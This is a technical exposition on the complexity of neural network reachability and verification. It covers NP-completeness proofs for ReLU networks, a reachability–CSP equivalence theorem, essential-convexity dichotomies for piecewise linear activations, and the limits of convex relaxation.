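Sälzer and Lange guess something else, namely which piece of its function each node uses. For a ReLU node this takes one bit:

- If the node is active, replace h = ReLU(s) with h = s and s ≥ 0.
- If it is inactive, replace h = ReLU(s) with h = 0 and s ≤ 0.

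Together with the weighted sums and the two specifications, these conditions form a linear program with a variable for every node, which can be solved in polynomial time. If an input and its output meet the specifications, the bits recording which nodes are on or off give a solvable program. Conversely, a solution to any of these programs contains such an input. The certificate therefore identifies one row of the case table, and checking it means solving that row's linear program. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes, for which the certificate has 300 bits, while the table could have up to 2³⁰⁰ rows.

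The same proof works for every piecewise linear function with rational pieces, if the certificate identifies a piece for each node. Where the function jumps between pieces, some inequalities become strict, and an extra variable handles these as in ordinary linear programming.

This also gives the missing bound on input length. All the coefficients of the linear program come directly from the instance, so if the program is solvable, it has a solution of polynomial length. That solution includes an input, so a short input exists whenever any input does, and the 2017 certificate was valid after all. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) uses the corrected certificate for networks with four nodes per layer, guessing a rational input of polynomial bit length and evaluating the network exactly. Exact evaluation takes little computation because each layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, which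 lengthens the numbers by roughly the total length of that layer's weights and biases.

Sälzer and Lange also considered turning the bits into integer variables of a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Unlike guessing the pieces, the usual translation needs an upper limit on the size of every node's weighted sum. In general, such limits exist only if the input specification bounds every input.

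Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that the repaired argument is a special case of a 1985 result by Eduardo Sontag. Sontag classified statements about real numbers that use addition and order but no multiplication of variables. The number of alternations between "there exist" and "for all" determines a statement's level in the polynomial hierarchy. A piecewise linear network can be written as a formula of this kind, with length proportional to the network's size. Reachability only adds "there exist" in front, so it belongs to the first level, NP.

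### The gadget that accepted every formula

For NP-hardness, Katz and colleagues turned a 3SAT formula with m clauses into a network with one input per logical variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. They assembled it from small networks called gadgets. The gadget for "not" computes 1 − x. The gadget for a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ (a literal is a variable or its negation) computes

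1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Thanks to the ReLU, a clause with three true literals counts no more than a clause with one. The output node adds up the clauses, and the output specification demands the total m.

This is correct as long as every input is 0 or 1. An input specification cannot enforce that, since linear inequalities joined by "and" always describe a convex set, and {0, 1} is not convex. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted each input to the range from 0 to 1, added the gadget

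ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for a small ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to leave only values of x within ε of 0 or 1, and they loosened the condition on the total slightly to allow for these small deviations.

Sälzer and Lange found that the gadget does not exclude any values. Its two terms are positive only near the ends of the range. At x = 2ε, for example, both are 0, which the specification allows. The reduction therefore fails, because every input can be set to 1/2. Every literal is then 1/2, negated or not, so the literals in each clause add up to 3/2 and each clause gadget outputs 1. The total is m, so every formula becomes a yes-instance, even if it is unsatisfiable.

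In the repaired version each input has the gadget

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2.

The first two terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so bool(x) is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. The output specification requires bool(x) = 0 for every input and a total of exactly m. No ε is needed, and the other gadgets are unchanged. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and his co-authors also fixed the hardness proof in an extended version of their article, but did not correct the argument for membership in NP.

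Wurm avoids the problem differently, by changing how the network encodes literals. The literal a becomes 2(x − 1/2), cut off below at 0 and above at 1, and "not a" becomes 2(1/2 − x) with the same cut-offs. Each cut-off function takes two ReLU nodes. At x = 1/2 both literals are 0, so the input that satisfied every formula in the faulty reduction now satisfies no clause. No input gives a higher output than the 0/1 input obtained by rounding it, so the specification need not require inputs to be 0 or 1. It only needs the condition "the output is at least m". If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds m − 1.

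### A complete encoding of 3SAT

The reduction becomes shorter if the clauses move out of the network and into the input specification. Take the formula

(a or b or not c) and (not a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c).

The input specification has one inequality per clause:

a + b + (1 − c) ≥ 1

(1 − a) + b + c ≥ 1

(1 − a) + (1 − b) + (1 − c) ≥ 1

The network has two ReLU nodes per variable. For b they compute ReLU(2b − 1) and ReLU(1 − 2b), and the output specification requires

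ReLU(2b − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2b) = 1.

At most one of the two terms is positive, so their sum is |2b − 1|. It equals 1 only at b = 0 and b = 1; at b = 1/4, for example, it is 1/2. The output specification contains the same equation for a and for c. The six nodes form a single hidden layer, and the output layer passes their values on.

In any solution to the reachability question, the output specification forces a, b and c to be 0 or 1. The left side of each inequality then equals the number of true literals in its clause, which must be at least 1, so the solution is a satisfying assignment. Conversely, every satisfying assignment meets both specifications. For example, the satisfying assignment a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 makes two literals true in each clause, and the pairs of nodes output (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), each summing to 1.

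At a = b = c = 1/2 the left side of every inequality is 3/2, so this point also meets the input specification. The same is true for every 3SAT formula, so the inequalities alone can be satisfied whether or not the formula can. All six ReLU nodes output 0 at this point, however, and it fails the output specification. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU nodes. A formula with n variables needs 2n of them, and writing down the whole instance takes time proportional to the length of the formula, so reachability for ReLU networks is NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange's certificate shows that the problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

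### The equivalence theorem

These gadgets only work for ReLU, and a different activation function would call for new ones. Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, found a general statement that makes most of this work unnecessary. The graph of a function f is the relation that holds between x and y when y = f(x). Let f₁, …, fₛ be any functions from the real numbers to the real numbers. The theorem concerns two problems:

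- reachability for networks in which every node applies the identity or one of f₁, …, fₛ;
- the CSP over the real numbers whose language consists of ≤, x + y = z, {1} and the graphs of f₁, …, fₛ.

Each of these problems reduces to the other in linear time.

To turn a network into constraints, one proceeds as follows.

1. Introduce a variable for each input and two variables for each node v, one for its weighted sum v_sum and one for its output v_out.
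2. For each node, write the equation between v_sum, the outputs of the previous layer and the bias, using only x + y = z and {1}. The doubling trick keeps the number of constraints proportional to the number of bits in the weights.
3. Add the constraint v_out = f(v_sum) if the node applies f, or v_out = v_sum if it applies the identity.
4. Write both specifications as constraints in the same way as the weighted sums.

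If an input solves the reachability question, running the network on it gives values for all these variables that satisfy every constraint. Conversely, in any solution of the CSP, the constraints determine the node variables layer by layer from the input variables, because each f assigns exactly one output to each sum. The solution therefore contains the values that the network computes on that input, and they meet both specifications.

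The translation from constraints to a network is even simpler.

1. Make every variable of the CSP an input of the network.
2. Put all constraints of the forms x ≤ y, x + y = z and x = 1 into the input specification.
3. For each constraint y = f(x), add two nodes to the hidden layer. One applies f to x, and the other is an identity node that copies y.
4. Require in the output specification that these two nodes have the same output.

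An input meets both specifications exactly when it satisfies every constraint. All the nodes are in the same hidden layer, since each takes a single input and none takes another node's output.

The function f appears as a symbol in both problems, and neither translation evaluates it. The theorem therefore also covers functions with irrational values, such as the sigmoid, and even functions that no computer can evaluate.

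### One network in both directions

Take a network with one input x and two ReLU nodes, one after the other:

u = ReLU(x − 1)

y = ReLU(3 − 2u)

Let the input specification be 0 ≤ x ≤ 4 and the output specification y ≥ 2. The translation uses e for the number 1, z for 0, and k₂, k₃ and k₄ for 2, 3 and 4. The weighted sums of the two nodes are s and t.

| Part of the instance | Constraints |
|---|---|
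| Constants | e = 1; z + z = z; e + e = k₂; k₂ + e = k₃; k₂ + k₂ = k₄ |
| First node | s + e = x; u = ReLU(s) |
| Second node | u + u = d; t + d = k₃; y = ReLU(t) |
| Input specification | z ≤ x; x ≤ k₄ |
| Output specification | k₂ ≤ y |

The constraint s + e = x expresses s = x − 1 without a minus sign, and t + d = k₃ does the same for t = 3 − 2u. The problem has 11 variables and 13 constraints, of which only two involve ReLU. One solution has x = 3/2, which gives s = u = 1/2, d = 1, t = 2 and y = 2.

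Translating these constraints back produces a different network from the original. It has 11 inputs, one for each variable, and its input specification consists of the 11 linear constraints. The hidden layer has four nodes, which compute ReLU(s), a copy of u, ReLU(t) and a copy of y. The output specification requires the first two outputs to be equal and the last two to be equal.

In the original network, the second ReLU node depends on the result of the first. In the new one, u is an input, so both ReLU nodes can be computed in parallel. The input can contain a wrong value for u. For instance, if s = 1/2 and u = 0, the first two outputs are 1/2 and 0, which violates the output specification. The new network checks a completed calculation supplied as its input. It computes a different function from the original, but the reachability question has the same answer.

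### What belongs to the language and what to the instance

In the CSP, the activation functions determine the constraint language. The weights, biases, wiring, number of nodes and both specifications are part of the instance. One can therefore ask how hard reachability is for a given activation function and look for the answer among known results about CSPs. Schaefer and colleagues include reachability in their compendium of problems related to ∃R and note that complexity results for CSPs carry over to it directly.

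If the identity is the only activation function, its graph adds nothing to the language. The CSP is linear programming, and reachability is in P. For ReLU, the 3SAT encoding turns out to rest on a primitive positive definition. A number b belongs to {0, 1} exactly when

there exist p and q such that p = ReLU(2b − 1) and q = ReLU(1 − 2b) and p + q = 1.

The linear relations alone cannot define {0, 1}, since this set is not convex. Once {0, 1} is available, the CSP contains linear programming with variables restricted to 0 and 1, which is NP-complete. A similar definition would prove hardness for another function, and Wurm finds one for almost every non-linear activation function in use.

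Weights can be part of the instance because they are constants, which the doubling trick can handle. If a weight were unknown, its node would multiply two unknowns, and the constraint language has no relation for multiplication unless an activation function provides one.

The theorem also shows that limiting a network's depth does not make reachability easier, so long as the number of inputs is unlimited. Converting a network to constraints and back produces an equivalent instance with one hidden layer, however many the original had. The new network needs at least one input for every node of the original, so this conversion does not work when the number of inputs is small and fixed. In that case, the theorem does not settle whether depth affects the complexity.

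### Doing without identity nodes

The theorem allows nodes to use the identity as an activation function, but many networks apply the same non-linear function at every hidden node. The translation from networks to constraints works with or without identity nodes, so a fast algorithm for the CSP always gives a fast algorithm for reachability. Only the reverse translation, which transfers hardness from the CSP to networks, uses identity nodes. They carry the value of y to the output, where the specification compares it with f(x).

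For ReLU networks, two ReLU nodes can replace each identity node, because

s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

Two ReLU nodes can replace each identity node. The first has the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights as the identity node, and the second has the same values with their signs reversed. If the identity node outputs −3 and its outgoing weight is 1, the two ReLU nodes output 0 and 3, and the next layer receives 0 − 3 = −3 as before. Replacing every identity node this way at most doubles the number of nodes and quadruples the number of connections. Sälzer and Lange conclude that reachability remains NP-hard for networks that contain only ReLU nodes.

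Definitions of the output layer differ. Bollig states the hardness result for networks in which all layers except the last are ReLU layers. In Wurm's 2026 definition, the output nodes also apply the activation function, so a pure ReLU network has no negative outputs. To represent a value s that may be negative, one can output ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) separately and write their difference in the output specification. For the constraint y = ReLU(x), a shorter way is to add y ≥ 0 to the input specification, so that a ReLU node copies y unchanged. This loses no solutions because y cannot be negative.

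A different trick works for injective functions, which never take the same value twice. Sigmoid and tanh are examples. To test whether y = f(x), one node computes f(x), and a node in the next layer computes

f(f(x) − y).

A third node computes f(0), and the output specification requires the last two results to be equal. Because f is injective, they are equal only if f(x) − y is 0. For the sigmoid, f(0) is 1/2, so the specification could contain this value directly. The third node is useful when f(0) is irrational, because a specification may contain only rational numbers.

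This trick requires y to reach the second layer without passing through a node in the first, so the network needs connections that skip a layer. In a strictly layered network without identity nodes, y would arrive as f(y), and the subtraction would compare f(x) with f(y) instead of with y. The hardness proof for layered sigmoid networks therefore still assumes identity nodes. Networks with step functions also need them, because a node with only two possible outputs cannot pass on an arbitrary real number.

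### What the specifications must be able to express

The reverse translation puts linear relations between inputs into the input specification and equalities between outputs into the output specification. Sälzer and Lange also study simple specifications, in which each inequality contains only one variable. The theorem still holds under this restriction if the output layer may contain identity nodes. An output node can then compute f(x) − y, and the specification only has to require that this output is 0. Similarly, a constraint such as x₁ + x₂ = x₃ can become an output x₁ + x₂ − x₃ that must be 0.

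A more expressive specification language would make the identity nodes unnecessary. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) defines verification with a single property P that may refer to inputs and outputs together. If P can contain linear equations, it can equate an output f(x) directly with an input y, so no node has to carry y through the network. The reverse translation then works for every activation function.

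The same work also uses "reachability" for a different problem, computing the largest and smallest values that a function of the network's output takes over a set of inputs, possibly with an error of up to ε. The reverse translation needs to require that f(x) − y is exactly 0, and an error margin makes this impossible. If the difference only has to be small, the inputs may contain slightly wrong intermediate values, and these errors can add up or grow in a deep calculation. The equivalence with the CSP then no longer follows. The problem is still NP-hard for ReLU networks, because the largest output of the clause-counting network is m for a satisfiable formula and at most m − 1 for any other, so the two cases can be told apart if the error is below 1/2.

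## Piecewise linear activations: polynomial time or NP-complete

By the equivalence theorem, reachability for an activation function is as hard as the CSP whose relations are ≤, x + y = z, {1} and the function's graph. If the function has finitely many straight pieces with rational coefficients, its graph is semilinear, meaning that finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients, combined using "and", "or" and "not", define it. In their 2012 work on essential convexity, Bodirsky and colleagues determined the complexity of every CSP that adds finitely many semilinear relations to ≤, x + y = z and {1}. Their criterion is geometric and takes only a few lines to check for an activation function.

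### Essential convexity

A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. It is essentially convex if each such segment has only finitely many points outside the set. The plane without the line x = y is essentially convex but not convex, since a segment between two of its points crosses the line at most once. The set {0, 1} is not essentially convex, since every point strictly between 0 and 1 is outside it.

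A line meets a semilinear relation in finitely many intervals and isolated points, so if infinitely many points of a segment are missing from the relation, a whole interval is missing. The two ends of such a segment are witnesses that the relation is not essentially convex.

The theorem concerns a finite language Γ of semilinear relations that includes ≤, x + y = z and {1}. CSP(Γ) is in P if every relation in Γ is essentially convex, and is NP-complete otherwise. As with networks, membership in NP follows by guessing a linear piece for each constraint.

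### Why essentially convex relations are easy

Bodirsky and colleagues show that a semilinear relation is essentially convex exactly when a list of implications of the following form defines it:

if p₁ = 0 and … and pₖ = 0, then p₀ ≤ 0.

Each pᵢ is a linear expression with rational coefficients, such as 2x − y + 3. If there are no premises, an ordinary inequality remains. The conclusion may also be "false", so x ≠ y can be written as "if x − y = 0, then false". A strict inequality p < 0 combines p ≤ 0 with p ≠ 0.

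Such implications define only essentially convex relations. Suppose that two points a and b satisfy an implication, but infinitely many points between them violate it. The premises hold at every violating point. A linear expression that is 0 at two points of a line is 0 on the whole line, so the premises also hold at a and b. If the conclusion is "false", then a and b violate the implication, which is a contradiction. Otherwise, p₀ ≤ 0 holds at a and b, and therefore everywhere between them, so no point between them violates the implication, which is again a contradiction.

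The proof of the converse is by induction on the dimension of the relation S. The closure of S, which is S together with its limit points, is convex because S is essentially convex, and ordinary linear inequalities describe it. The added points lie on finitely many flat sets of lower dimension, such as lines in a plane. Inside each flat set, S is again essentially convex and has a lower dimension, so by induction implications describe it there. Adding the equations of the flat set as premises makes these implications correct in the whole space.

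Linear programming can decide a list of such implications, much as forced moves decide Horn clauses over {0, 1}:

1. Collect all implications without premises in a linear program L.
2. If L has no solution, answer no.
3. For each remaining implication, compute the maximum and minimum of every premise expression pᵢ over L. If they are all 0, the premises hold at every solution of L, so add the conclusion to L. If the conclusion is "false", answer no.
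4. Return to step 2 if step 3 added anything. Otherwise answer yes.

Each implication enters L at most once, so the number of linear programs is polynomial. A final yes is also correct. Every implication still outside L has a premise expression that is nonzero somewhere on L, so the points of L where it is 0 form a slice of lower dimension. Because L is convex, finitely many such slices cannot cover it. Some point of L therefore lies outside all of them, and every remaining implication holds at that point because one of its premises fails.

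One example has the inequalities x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2, x + y ≥ 4 and z ≥ 1, together with the conditions "if x = y, then z ≤ 1" and "x ≠ 2z". The inequalities force x = y = 2, so the algorithm adds z ≤ 1. Now z must be 1, which makes x = 2z and violates the last condition, so the constraints have no solution. Without the implication they would have one, for example x = y = z = 2.

### Why a gap makes the problem hard

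Suppose Γ contains a semilinear relation S that is not essentially convex. Bodirsky and colleagues prove that S has witnesses p and q with rational coordinates, and they use these to build a variable with two possible ranges of values.

1. Restrict S to the line through p and q. The condition "p + t(q − p) belongs to S" is a primitive positive definition of a set of numbers t, because the linear relations can express equations with rational coefficients. The set contains 0 and 1, and an interval between them is missing.
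2. Choose a missing interval that is almost as long as any missing interval between 0 and 1, and call its length 5d. Since no gap is much longer, the set has points within a distance d of both ends.
3. Extend the interval by d on both sides, which makes its length 7d, and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The result is a definable set U that has a point in [0, 1/7], a point in [6/7, 1], and none from 1/7 to 6/7.
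4. Read values near 0 as false and values near 1 as true.

The reduction starts from an NP-complete variant of 3SAT. Its instances are lists of triples of variables, and the question is whether some assignment makes exactly one variable in each triple true. For each triple, one writes

6/7 ≤ v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≤ 11/7

and requires every variable to lie in U. If no variable of a triple is true, the sum is at most 3/7. With one true variable it lies between 6/7 and 9/7, and with two or three it is at least 12/7. The two inequalities therefore hold exactly when one variable is true. The margins of 1/7 matter because the ends of a gap need not belong to S. If S consists of the numbers below 0 and above 1, for example, it contains points as close to 0 and 1 as one likes, but neither 0 nor 1 itself.

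The argument needs rational witnesses because step 1 uses p and q as coefficients. Bodirsky and colleagues give an example of a relation that is not semilinear and has no rational witnesses. The relation is the strip −1 ≤ x + y ≤ 1 without the points of the line y = √2·x that lie strictly inside the strip. Its only witnesses are the two points where the line meets the edges of the strip, and both are irrational. The CSP with this relation is still in P. The only rational point on the line is the origin, so replacing the relation with the strip without the origin, which is essentially convex, does not change the answer to any instance. Irrational values cause a similar difficulty for some curved activation functions.

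### Every non-affine function is on the hard side

An affine function has the form f(x) = ax + b. If a and b are rational, its graph is the solution set of a linear equation, so reachability is in P. No non-affine function defined on all real numbers has an essentially convex graph.

Suppose that the graph of f is essentially convex. The segment between any two points of the graph has exactly one point above each x between them, so f agrees with the segment at all but finitely many of these x. If the x-range of one such segment contains that of another, the two segments agree at infinitely many points and so lie on the same line. Therefore a single affine function g agrees with f at all but finitely many points of every bounded interval. Now suppose that f(c) ≠ g(c) for some c. The segment from (c, f(c)) to a point of the graph on the line of g meets that line only at its end. But the graph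 lies on the line at all but finitely many x in between, so infinitely many points of the segment are missing from the graph, which contradicts essential convexity. Hence f = g.

Wurm used the theorem to show that, for networks that may also contain identity nodes, reachability is NP-complete for every non-affine piecewise linear activation function with rational coefficients. The table gives rational witnesses for six functions. In each row, no point strictly between the two witnesses lies on the graph.

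| Activation function | Witnesses | Their midpoint | Value of f there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (−1, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1/2) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU: x if x ≥ 0, otherwise x/10 | (−1, −1/10) and (1, 1) | (0, 9/20) | 0 |
| Absolute value | (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Sign: −1, 0 or 1 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| Step: 0 if x < 0, otherwise 1 | (−1, 0) and (1, 1) | (0, 1/2) | 1 |
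| Clipped identity: x, cut off at −1 and 1 | (0, 0) and (2, 1) | (1, 1/2) | 1 |

For ReLU, the first step of the hardness proof already gives a two-valued variable. The point (−1, 0) + t·(2, 1) lies on the graph exactly when

t = ReLU(2t − 1),

and the only solutions are t = 0 and t = 1. One ReLU constraint thus does the work for which the earlier 3SAT encoding used two.

A more extreme case is the function f with f(0) = 1 and f(x) = 0 for every other x. A node that receives a random input from an interval outputs 0 with probability 1. The graph of f is semilinear, and the points (0, 1) and (1, 0) witness that it is not essentially convex. The points between them have the form (t, 1 − t) with 0 < t < 1, and none of them is on the graph because f(t) = 0 there. The equation f(t) = 1 − t therefore has exactly the solutions 0 and 1, and reachability is NP-complete. Deleting (0, 1) from the graph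 leaves the line y = 0 without the origin, which is essentially convex but is not the graph of an activation function on all real numbers, because it assigns no value to x = 0.

### How far the classification reaches

A leaky ReLU whose left piece has slope 999/1000 is almost the identity, but reachability for it is NP-complete, just as it is for ReLU. The criterion therefore does not measure how far a function is from being affine.

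The theorem classifies each language as a whole, so an NP-complete language can still have many easy instances. For example, a single linear program decides an instance if the input specification keeps every ReLU node on one of its two pieces. NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP.

The theorem as stated requires finitely many pieces. The floor function, which rounds down to an integer, has infinitely many, so its graph is not semilinear. The hardness argument still applies because (0, 0) and (1, 1) are rational witnesses, but membership in NP needs a different argument. Since y is the floor of x exactly when y is an integer and y ≤ x < y + 1, reachability becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Such programs are known to be in NP.

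The boundary between polynomial time and NP-hardness is the same for finding the largest output as for answering a yes-or-no question. Bodirsky and colleagues show that maximizing a linear expression over the solutions is in P when all the relations are essentially convex, and NP-hard otherwise. If the language includes strict inequalities or ≠, there may be no largest value, and their algorithm then returns the bound that solutions approach but do not reach.

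### Convex relaxation as a change of language

Suppose that the weighted sum s of a ReLU node always lies between L and U, with L < 0 < U. On this range, the graph consists of a segment from (L, 0) to (0, 0) and another from there to (U, U). Its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, is the triangle with these three corners. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the triangle with three inequalities:

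h ≥ 0, h ≥ s and h ≤ U(s − L)/(U − L).

A convex relaxation replaces h = ReLU(s) with these inequalities. Doing this at every node turns the instance into a linear program.

The relaxation thus replaces a relation that is not essentially convex with a convex one. By a lemma of Bodirsky and colleagues, every closed convex semilinear relation has a primitive positive definition from ≤, x + y = z and {1}, so linear programs can already express the triangles. The bounds L and U vary from node to node, but they are rational coefficients, and the doubling trick keeps their definitions short.

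Since the triangle contains the graph, every solution of the original instance also solves the relaxed one. If the relaxed instance has no solution, the network is safe. If it has a solution, the network may still be safe, because that solution may put some node at a point of the triangle that is not on the graph.

The small network of the first section shows both outcomes. It has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ + h₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and its largest output is 1. Both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so the upper edge of each triangle is h ≤ (s + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

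y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 1/2 ≤ 3/2.

The relaxed instance reaches this value at the input (1, 1/2). Both weighted sums are 1/2 there, and each node actually outputs 1/2, but the triangles allow an output of 3/4.

| Output specification | Exact answer | Relaxed answer |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 3/4 | yes | yes |
| y ≥ 5/4 | no | yes (false alarm) |
| y ≥ 3/2 | no | yes (false alarm) |
| y ≥ 7/4 | no | no |

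*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) lists where such relaxations lose precision. They lose it at each node whose weighted sum can have either sign. (If the sign is fixed, the graph on that range is a line segment, which is its own convex hull.) They also lose it when computing L and U recursively, because loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in later layers. Finally, they lose it by treating nodes separately, which ignores how the nodes' sums depend on each other. Ignoring this dependence causes all of the error in the example. Relaxing both nodes together, by taking the convex hull of all possible values of (x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂), would give a maximum of exactly 1, since a linear expression has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

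Stronger relaxations of this kind cannot remove all false alarms. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves, for its model of verification, that no fixed convex relaxation, however large its finite resources, has bounded error across all ReLU networks. This result does not depend on P ≠ NP. A complete verifier must therefore combine relaxation with another method, usually a search over cases.

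The error also depends on how a network computes its function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by a single-layer network on which relaxing several nodes together is exact. False alarms for these functions therefore come from the choice of network and can in principle be avoided.

### Languages that contain only addition

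Jonsson and Thapper extend the dichotomy to all semilinear languages that contain x + y = z, even if they lack ≤ or {1}. Without ≤ or {1}, some languages that include relations with gaps become solvable in polynomial time.

One reason is trivial: as in Schaefer's theorem, setting every variable to 0 solves every instance if all the relations allow it.

A language can also be easy because its gaps do not matter far from the origin. Take x + y = z, {1} and the relation |x| ≥ 1. The last relation is not essentially convex, since everything between −1 and 1 is missing. With ≤ in the language, one could add −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and obtain a variable with the two values −1 and 1. Without ≤, one cannot confine a variable to a bounded range unless one fixes its value completely. Jonsson and Thapper solve such instances with an algorithm they call affine consistency:

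1. Start with the space A of all assignments.
2. For each constraint, intersect A with the assignments that satisfy it, and replace A by the smallest solution set of linear equations that contains this intersection.
3. Repeat until A no longer changes. Answer no if A is empty and yes otherwise.

In the example, A becomes empty only if the equations contradict each other or force a variable x, constrained by |x| ≥ 1, to have a fixed value between −1 and 1. Otherwise A extends far enough from the origin to avoid all the gaps at once. The algorithm is correct for every semilinear language that contains x + y = z and {1} but cannot define a bounded set of numbers with more than one element.

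Other gaps are harmless because no instance can isolate them without the constant 1. Consider the open square 1 < x < 2, 0 < y < 1, and remove the points with x = 3/2 and 1/4 ≤ y ≤ 3/4. If the language contained {1}, one could fix x at 3/2, which would force y below 1/4 or above 3/4 and give a two-valued variable. With only x + y = z and this relation, one cannot fix x, because multiplying a solution by a number close to 1 moves x away from 3/2 while preserving all the equations and the bounds of the square. This works because the gap lies on a line that misses the origin. Jonsson and Thapper remove the whole line from the relation, which makes it essentially convex without changing the answer to any instance.

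For networks, the extension shows that reachability does not get easier for any piecewise linear f that is not affine, even if the specifications may contain equations but no inequalities. When {1} is in the language, NP-hardness requires a relation that is not essentially convex, which the graph of f provides, and a definable bounded set with at least two elements. To find such a set, one can draw a line through a point on the leftmost piece and a point of the graph that is not on the line containing that piece. Infinitely many slopes are possible, so one can avoid those of the leftmost and rightmost pieces. The line then meets each of these two unbounded pieces at most once, so its intersection with the graph is bounded.

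It can be difficult to tell whether a language's constraint problem is solvable in polynomial time or NP-complete. If the language contains ≤ and {1}, it is enough to check whether each relation is essentially convex, which Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for statements about real numbers can do. For languages with x + y = z alone, the criterion depends on every relation the language can define, and Jonsson and Thapper left open whether any algorithm can test it.

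### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying its input by a number λ ≥ 0 multiplies its output by λ. The same holds for leaky ReLU and the absolute value. Suppose the specifications are also homogeneous, meaning that their inequalities have no constant terms other than 0, as in 2y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0. If none of these inequalities is strict, every instance is a yes-instance, because the input 0 gives the output 0, which satisfies them all.

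A single strict inequality restores the full difficulty. In any solution with e > 0, one can divide all values by e, and the result is a solution with e = 1. Jonsson and Thapper use this rescaling to bring the constant 1 back into homogeneous languages. For the 3SAT encoding, one replaces every 1 with the variable e. A truth value b satisfies

b = ReLU(2b − e),

so it is 0 or e, and the clause "a or b or not c" becomes a + b + (e − c) ≥ e. Setting everything to 0 satisfies all of these constraints, and only the condition e > 0 excludes it. Reachability for ReLU networks without biases is therefore NP-complete as soon as the specifications may contain one strict inequality.

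For the step function in the table above, removing the biases has no effect even with non-strict specifications. A step node whose weighted sum is 0 outputs 1, so it can supply the constant 1 without a bias.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove NP-completeness for an even more restricted problem. The network has one hidden ReLU layer, one output and no biases, and the problem is to decide whether any input, with no constraints on it, gives an output above 0. They reduce from the problem of deciding whether the vertices of a graph with positive or negative integer edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex. For each edge between i and j with weight w, two hidden nodes compute ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ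 − xᵢ), and the output adds w times their sum, which is w·|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. Other inputs combine several splits. Take three vertices, with weight 1 on the edges 1–2 and 1–3 and weight −3 on the edge 2–3. The input (0, 1, 3) gives 1 + 3 − 6 = −2. Thresholds between 0 and 1 separate vertex 1 from the others, a split of weight 2, and thresholds between 1 and 3 separate vertex 3, a split of weight −2. Multiplying each split's weight by the length of its threshold range and adding the results gives the same output, 1·2 + 2·(−2) = −2. In general, the output is a sum of split weights multiplied by non-negative lengths, so it can be positive only if some split has positive weight. In this example, the split that separates vertex 1 has weight 2, and the input (1, 0, 0) gives that weight as the output.

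Rescaling also shows that the problem stays NP-hard when inputs are restricted to a small region. If an input gives a positive output, so does every smaller positive multiple of it, and some of these multiples lie in any given ball around the origin. Froese and colleagues use suitable biases to move the origin to any point z, so the hardness holds for an arbitrarily small ball or box around z. Reducing the robustness margin ε therefore does not by itself make verification tractable.

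Estimating the largest output is no easier. Over a box around the origin, the maximum output of a network without biases is 0 if no input gives a positive output, and positive otherwise. An estimate correct to within any multiplicative factor would distinguish these cases. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) therefore prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any such factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer.

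## Curved activations and the existential theory of the reals

The NP membership and NP-hardness proofs for piecewise linear functions both fail for a curved function such as eˣ. The membership proof relies on guessing a linear piece for every node, but a curved graph has no linear pieces. The hardness proof requires two rational points of the graph with a gap between them, but the graph of eˣ has only one rational point, (0, 1), because e^q is irrational for every rational q other than 0. The hardness proof can be repaired for practically every activation function, but the membership proof cannot be repaired unless NP = ∃R.

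### NP-hardness without rational points

Some curved functions have the rational points they need. The graph of 2ˣ passes through (0, 1) and (1, 2) and lies below the segment between them, so the earlier gap argument applies to it directly. For eˣ one has to manufacture the points. Wurm does this for every function f that is continuous on some interval and not affine there:

1. Choose a smaller interval with rational ends on which f is still not affine.
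2. Find rational numbers c and d in it at which f departs from its chord, meaning that f((c + d)/2) differs from (f(c) + f(d))/2.
3. Rescale the argument so that c becomes 0 and d becomes 1, and call the new function F.
4. Form g(x) = F(x) + F(1 − x) − F(0) − F(1).

Both g(0) and g(1) are 0, so (0, 0) and (1, 0) lie on the graph of g. At the midpoint, g(1/2) = 2F(1/2) − F(0) − F(1), which is not 0 by the choice of c and d. Since g is continuous, it stays away from 0 on an interval around 1/2, and this interval is the gap. The values F(0) and F(1) may be irrational, but g still has a primitive positive definition, because a constraint such as u = F(0) introduces the value as a variable instead of a constant.

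For eˣ one can take c = 0 and d = 1, which gives g(1/2) = 2√e − 1 − e ≈ −0.42. This g is strictly convex, so it has no zeros besides 0 and 1. The equation

eˣ + e¹⁻ˣ = 1 + e

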